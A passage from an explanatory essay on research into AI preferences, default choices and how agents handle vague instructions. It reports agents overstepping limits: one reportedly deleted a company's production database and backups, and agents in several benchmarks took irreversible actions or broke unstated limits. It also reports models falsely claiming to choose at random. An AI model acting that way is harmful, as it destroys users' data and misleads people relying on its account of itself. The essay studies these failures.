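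Each model then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. The researchers told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving a number of lives in a particular country, if its work won a competition. They compared work written for an outcome near the top of the model's own ranking with work written for one near the bottom. A panel of other models judged 8,400 pairs without seeing which outcome was at stake.

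| Difference in the instructions | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, compared with low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best, compared with not urging it | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", compared with "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, compared with none | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit from the preferred outcome. Urging the model to do its best improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. The models also wrote worse when winning would cause harm, so they were not simply ignoring the consequences.

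But the experiment measures effort rather than choice. A model may try to write a good essay for any legitimate sponsor and still fund its preferred cause if it controls the money. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. So the rankings can predict some choices beyond those between two given options, but they are poor evidence that a model will work towards the outcomes it ranks highest.

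### Random errors and the "hot mess"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study a different kind of incoherence. They ask whether a model that fails tends to make the same mistake each time or different mistakes, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. If the right answer is 10 and a model always answers 12, its squared error of 4 is all bias. If it answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time, its average answer is right, and its squared error, still 4, is all variance. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

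Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. On all the tasks, errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question and found that the longer ones had a higher share of random error, although their accuracy was about the same. Across different questions, part of the link between length and random error may arise because harder questions take longer and leave more room for random mistakes.

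Model size had no consistent effect on how random the errors were. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became less random, while their errors on the hardest questions stayed about as random or became more so. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimization procedure, and bias fell much faster than variance as the networks got larger. They suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

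Critics replied that error-incoherence has little to do with coherence as decision theorists understand it, where an agent is incoherent if its preferences conflict, for example by forming a cycle. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question has an error-incoherence of 0, while a nearly perfect model can score close to 1 if its few remaining errors are random. A player who deliberately varies her moves, like a footballer taking penalties, may also look incoherent even if varying them is her best strategy.

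The critics are right about the word, and the researchers have since clarified that they use it only to describe how a model's errors divide into bias and variance. Their finding still matters for predicting accidents. But bias and variance can be calculated only where there is a correct answer or another fixed target, so the method can't show whether a model has ranked two options when neither is correct.

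### Which notion of coherence each test measures

An agent with missing preferences could do well on some of these tests and badly on others, depending on its selection rule.

| What the test measures | Studies | How an agent with missing preferences might do |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable choices between two options | Mazeika and colleagues | Well, if its selection rule never varies |
| Answers that stay on the menu | Buchanan and Foster | Well, if it follows instructions |
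| Choices that fit one ranking | Mazeika and colleagues; Chawla and colleagues | Well with a fixed ranking as its selection rule, badly if it switches between rankings |
| Consistent responses to improvements | Ajayi and colleagues | Badly, if it chooses at random |
| Consistent values in dollars | Ford and colleagues | Badly, if it names different prices within the range where it is torn |
| Effort for preferred outcomes | Zhou and Ackerman | Well or badly, since even an agent with a full ranking may not work harder for its favourites |
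| Errors that repeat | Hägele and colleagues | Well or badly, since the test concerns tasks with a right answer |

The evidence that larger models have more complete preferences therefore comes mainly from the first and third rows, where a fixed selection rule and a complete ranking produce the same answers. A better test would let models of several sizes answer that neither option is better, and then apply the small improvement test. Researchers would also need to repeat it on the leading models of late 2026, which are more capable than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

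## What deployed models do when the choice is left open

Forced choices show what a model does when it must pick, though they reveal little about whether it lacks a preference. That behavior is often what matters to someone relying on the model, and researchers have measured many of these trained defaults.

### Random choices that aren't random

A request for a random number is the simplest case, because no answer is better than any other. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that open models give to each whole number in a range. For 15 model families, Ansari could compare versions from before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The comparison uses the distance from an even choice,

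½ Σ |P(n) − 1/N|,

where P(n) is the probability of the number n and N is how many numbers there are. This is the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. Instruction tuning made the choice less even in all 15 families. In a small Gemma 3 model choosing from 1 to 30, the distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966, when the highest possible value is 0.967. The tuned model gave 17 practically every time.

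People also favour certain numbers. In surveys that Ansari cites, 28.4% of 1,770 people asked to name a number from 0 to 9 said 7. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a stronger bias in one model, which picked 7 in 97% of 200 requests for a number from 1 to 10. It also picked 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When the instructions ruled out 42, it favoured 37 instead, picking it in 52% of cases.

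A developer who tells an agent to break ties at random may therefore get a fixed habit instead. Training doesn't have to cause this. Cullen and colleagues trained language models that choose at random, but they had to reward random choice specifically.

A default can also change with details that should make no difference, such as the language of the prompt. According to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each always chose the same side of a coin in Chinese. Kimi K2.5 chose almost evenly among whole numbers from −10 to 10 in English but always gave the same number in Chinese, so a developer who tested it only in English would have missed this default.

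Users also cannot rely on what a model says about its choice. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examines cases in which models had to choose between two social groups, such as men and women, and said they were choosing at random. The researchers asked each question twice, swapping the order of the groups. A model choosing at random would pick the same group both times in half of the cases, and one that always took the first option would never do so. Most of the models picked the same group both times in more than half of the cases.

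The order of the options also affects what models choose. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that, with four options, ChatGPT and Llama models tended to favour the first, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the bias is weaker in larger models and when models reason step by step. However, those tests used questions with a right answer. A model that knows the answer doesn't need a default, so better models would show less bias even if their defaults were just as strong. GPT-4o's tendency to answer "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car is better evidence about open choices.

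### Do different models make the same choice?

If models from different developers share a default, using several of them gives less protection than it seems. Whether they share one depends on the question. For numbers from 1 to 10, Ansari found that 7 was the favourite in 28 of 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format. For larger ranges, no number was the favourite in more than 42% of the combinations.

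*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports average similarity scores of 71% to 82% between different models' answers to 100 open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request will look similar anyway, because they share a topic and a format. *Artificial Hivemind* treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction.

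Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. Answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this is close to a worst case. They found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers.

Neither study compared the models with people, but Ballestero and colleagues did. Two people trying to give different answers matched far less often than two copies of a model. I think the evidence that a single model has strong defaults is good, but the evidence that all models share them is good only for certain questions.

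### Gaps that testing can miss

A model may answer an open question the same way every time, so asking it repeatedly doesn't always reveal that the question was open. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes tests in which models wrote ten programs for each of a set of basic Python tasks with incomplete descriptions. Depending on the model, all ten programs did the same thing on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks.

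Defaults can also differ between models with equal scores on a standard test. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed that such models could behave differently on cases unlike those in the test, because their training had not determined how to handle them.

Researchers have since found similar differences in language models. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares ten training runs of the small model Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. The researchers taught every run the same facts about invented people, cities and countries, and tested them on questions that required combining two of them. The runs scored between 0.30 and 0.54. When they trained a run that had scored 0.37 to imitate the internal representations of a stronger one, its score rose to between 0.48 and 0.55.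 Developers can therefore repair some of these differences, but only if they have a test that reveals them.

Chance may matter less in larger models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much training runs that differ only in random seed disagree about the next word. Late in training, runs of the larger models grew more alike again, while runs of the smaller models never did. The runs agreed sooner on common words than on rare ones, so they may still differ in unusual situations. If this pattern holds for the largest models, their defaults depend less on chance, but retraining with a new seed would probably reproduce a bad default too.

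### Agents that guess

A model's default choices do more damage when it can act. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS in which an agent reportedly deleted the company's production database and backups while working on a test environment. Its instructions had not limited it to the test environment.

Ji and colleagues gave coding agents 69 routine maintenance tasks, each in 32 wordings. The wordings differed in how clearly they described the action, how precisely they named its target and how much damage a mistake could do. The safe action stayed the same across all wordings of a task. The agents could run commands without approval.

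The agents asked the user a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and the software it ran in. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases. Most of these errors came from vague targets. When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9% of the agents' actions were entirely correct, compared with 8.6% when it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one".

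The amount of damage a mistake could do made almost no difference to whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained, and in 64.0% when it would spread to shared systems and be impossible to undo. Under a cautious selection rule, they would have acted much less often in the second case.

Ji and colleagues tested mostly small models. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It covered five models and four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, in 20,160 runs. Each of the 48 tasks had one version with full instructions and six that left something vague or omitted it. An agent succeeded only if it finished the task and kept to every limit in the full instructions, including any it had not been shown.

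| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the instructions omitted the limits, the agents finished as many tasks as before but broke the unstated limits in 95% of runs. These violations are the kind of harmful default that proponents of the specification-gap argument warn about when instructions leave a choice open. The agents can't be blamed for breaking rules they never saw, however, and the tasks made violations easy by including tools that could reach protected information.

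An agent's success with full instructions was also a poor predictor of its success without them. Of the five models, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates on the full versions and the lowest average success rates across the other six versions. A developer who picks an agent by its score on clear tasks could get one that handles unclear tasks badly.

### Agents ask when they are stuck

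Agents in three of the four harnesses asked for clarification in about 9% to 11% of the runs with incomplete instructions. In the fourth, they asked in 26.6%. Nobody answered these questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. They assumed that an agent that asked would then do as well as it did with full instructions:

estimated success = (successes without a question) + (share of runs with a question) × (success with full instructions),

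where the first term is a share of all runs.

On this estimate, answering the agents' questions would raise the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the limits were missing. Judging by these figures, agents asked questions in roughly a third of the runs without a goal and in about 4% of those without limits.

An agent that lacks a goal can't work, so it has a reason to ask, but a missing limit only gives it more options. Ji and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which agents asked more often as the target became vaguer but not as the possible damage grew. They suggest that a vague target gives an agent a definite question to ask, whereas danger alone does not. If so, agents are least likely to consult anyone when their instructions are most permissive.

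Asking for clarification also takes skill. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks with three to five gaps that they discover only as they work. One database task requires the agent to count "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could question a simulated person, who answered only relevant questions. The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

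| Model | Database queries, full information | Database queries, must ask | Coding, full information | Coding, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The test is demanding because an agent has to resolve every gap. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. At that rate, it would resolve all of four independent gaps in only about 14% of attempts. Real tasks may have fewer gaps, or gaps that matter less. Still, the models could have asked a person, but they usually continued with a wrong assumption.

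### What asking gains and what it costs

When agents do ask, their results improve, though usually not to the level they reach with full instructions. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from tasks in coding, office work and online tool use. Claude Opus 4.5 solved every tool task with full instructions. Its success rate fell to 47% with details missing and rose to 78% when it could ask a simulated user.

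Models differed greatly in how often they asked questions. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing, but it had already solved 79% by guessing. Each of GPT-5.2's questions helped less on the tool and office tasks. On the tool tasks, it gained about as much as Sonnet 4.5 but asked far more questions.

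Pu and colleagues then varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about how busy the user was. The table gives the results for 300 attempts at the tool tasks. Progress is the share of intermediate steps completed.

| What the instructions said about the user | Questions asked | Gain in progress from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things, but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
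| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, while the next 80 questions added only 2.3. A user running many agents may reasonably prefer the lower number of questions, especially since people who approve many requests in a row tend to stop reading them.

Asking for clarification late in a task can be worse than not asking at all. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes more than 6,000 runs in which agents received missing information at set points. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent was 10% of the way through a task, while information about which data to use stayed valuable until about halfway. After the midpoint, any clarification left agents doing worse than if they had received none.

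The best policy also depends on what else needs the user's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who supervises several agents, each of which can search for missing information, continue with other work or wait for an answer. Giving an agent more work to do in the meantime can lead it to ask sooner, which demands more of the person. So a rule that works well for one agent may overload someone who supervises twenty.

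### What OpenAI says its models should do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the spec contains hard rules that users and developers cannot override, most of them prohibitions, and defaults, which are the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. In the terms used here, the hard rules limit the permissible set, and the defaults serve as a selection rule.

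A model may adjust its default tone to fit the conversation, but it should depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only when someone explicitly tells it to. For actions with side effects, OpenAI lists considerations to weigh against finishing quickly and effectively, such as avoiding irreversible steps and keeping actions in proportion to the task. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also told models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

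That last phrase leaves the model to judge when to ask, which the agents in these studies did badly. The guidance on irreversible steps is more definite. Ji and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex agent, running a small OpenAI model, acted in 47.4% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 48.8% when it would be widespread and irreversible. In this test, the written preference for reversible actions had no visible effect on whether the agent acted. This result comes from only one small model, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

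OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment for situations that "their instructions don't explicitly address", while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision adds guidance on inferring what people want from earlier conversations and other context, and drops most of the detailed style rules.

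Relying on a model's judgment makes sense where it would take endless rules to cover every case, but it gives up some advantages of written defaults. OpenAI argues that specific guidance makes models more predictable and gives the public something to criticise, and that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs a model should make. These are good reasons to write down a selection rule even when several options are equally acceptable.

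Examples could show models and readers how to apply general values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar in practice to the old one. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers. Such examples don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases, where a model most needs a default.

### Whether training reaches the cases left open

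A written default affects behaviour only if training carries it over to new situations. OpenAI says this can fail because training cannot cover every situation and because a model may learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons.

In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a business assistant that must follow a written policy. For each request, the model chose one of seven actions: answer, ask for a missing fact, ask for confirmation, use one tool, use several, escalate to a person, or refuse. The researchers generated 300 cases from hidden rules that gave each case exactly one correct action.

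Some copies of the model then received extra training on three kinds of decision, such as whether to use a tool at once or ask for confirmation. Other copies received the same amount of general training. None of the extra material covered the choice between refusing a request and escalating it.

| Decision | General training | Targeted training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer or use a tool | 64.3% | 81.7% |
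| Use a tool or ask for confirmation | 55.2% | 75.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Refuse or escalate (not in the training) | 66.7% | 71.1% |

The training clearly improved two of the three decisions it covered. The 4.4-point gain on the decision it left out was too small to distinguish from chance. With only 45 such cases, the true effect could range from a small loss to a gain of about 13 points, so the result is weak evidence that no improvement carried over to that decision.

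Trinh and colleagues had more success when they rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions, as its improvement carried over between database and coding tasks. The two results are compatible, because asking about a gap takes the same skill in both kinds of task, whereas deciding when to escalate is different from deciding when to ask for confirmation. Developers may therefore be able to train a general habit of asking, but that training may not teach an agent when to hand a decision to a person.

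Letting the business assistant reason before it chose helped more than targeted training did. It did about equally well with and without reasoning on the kinds of policy covered in its training. On the 300 new cases, reasoning raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 88.0% when it gave its choice as a single token. Without reasoning, it was often confident and wrong, so an instruction to ask whenever its confidence was low would have missed many of its mistakes.

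This suggests that a written policy can guide a model in unfamiliar cases if the model can read the policy and has time to apply it. But each of Han and colleagues' cases had only one correct action. When a policy permits several actions, reasoning about the policy cannot determine which one to take.
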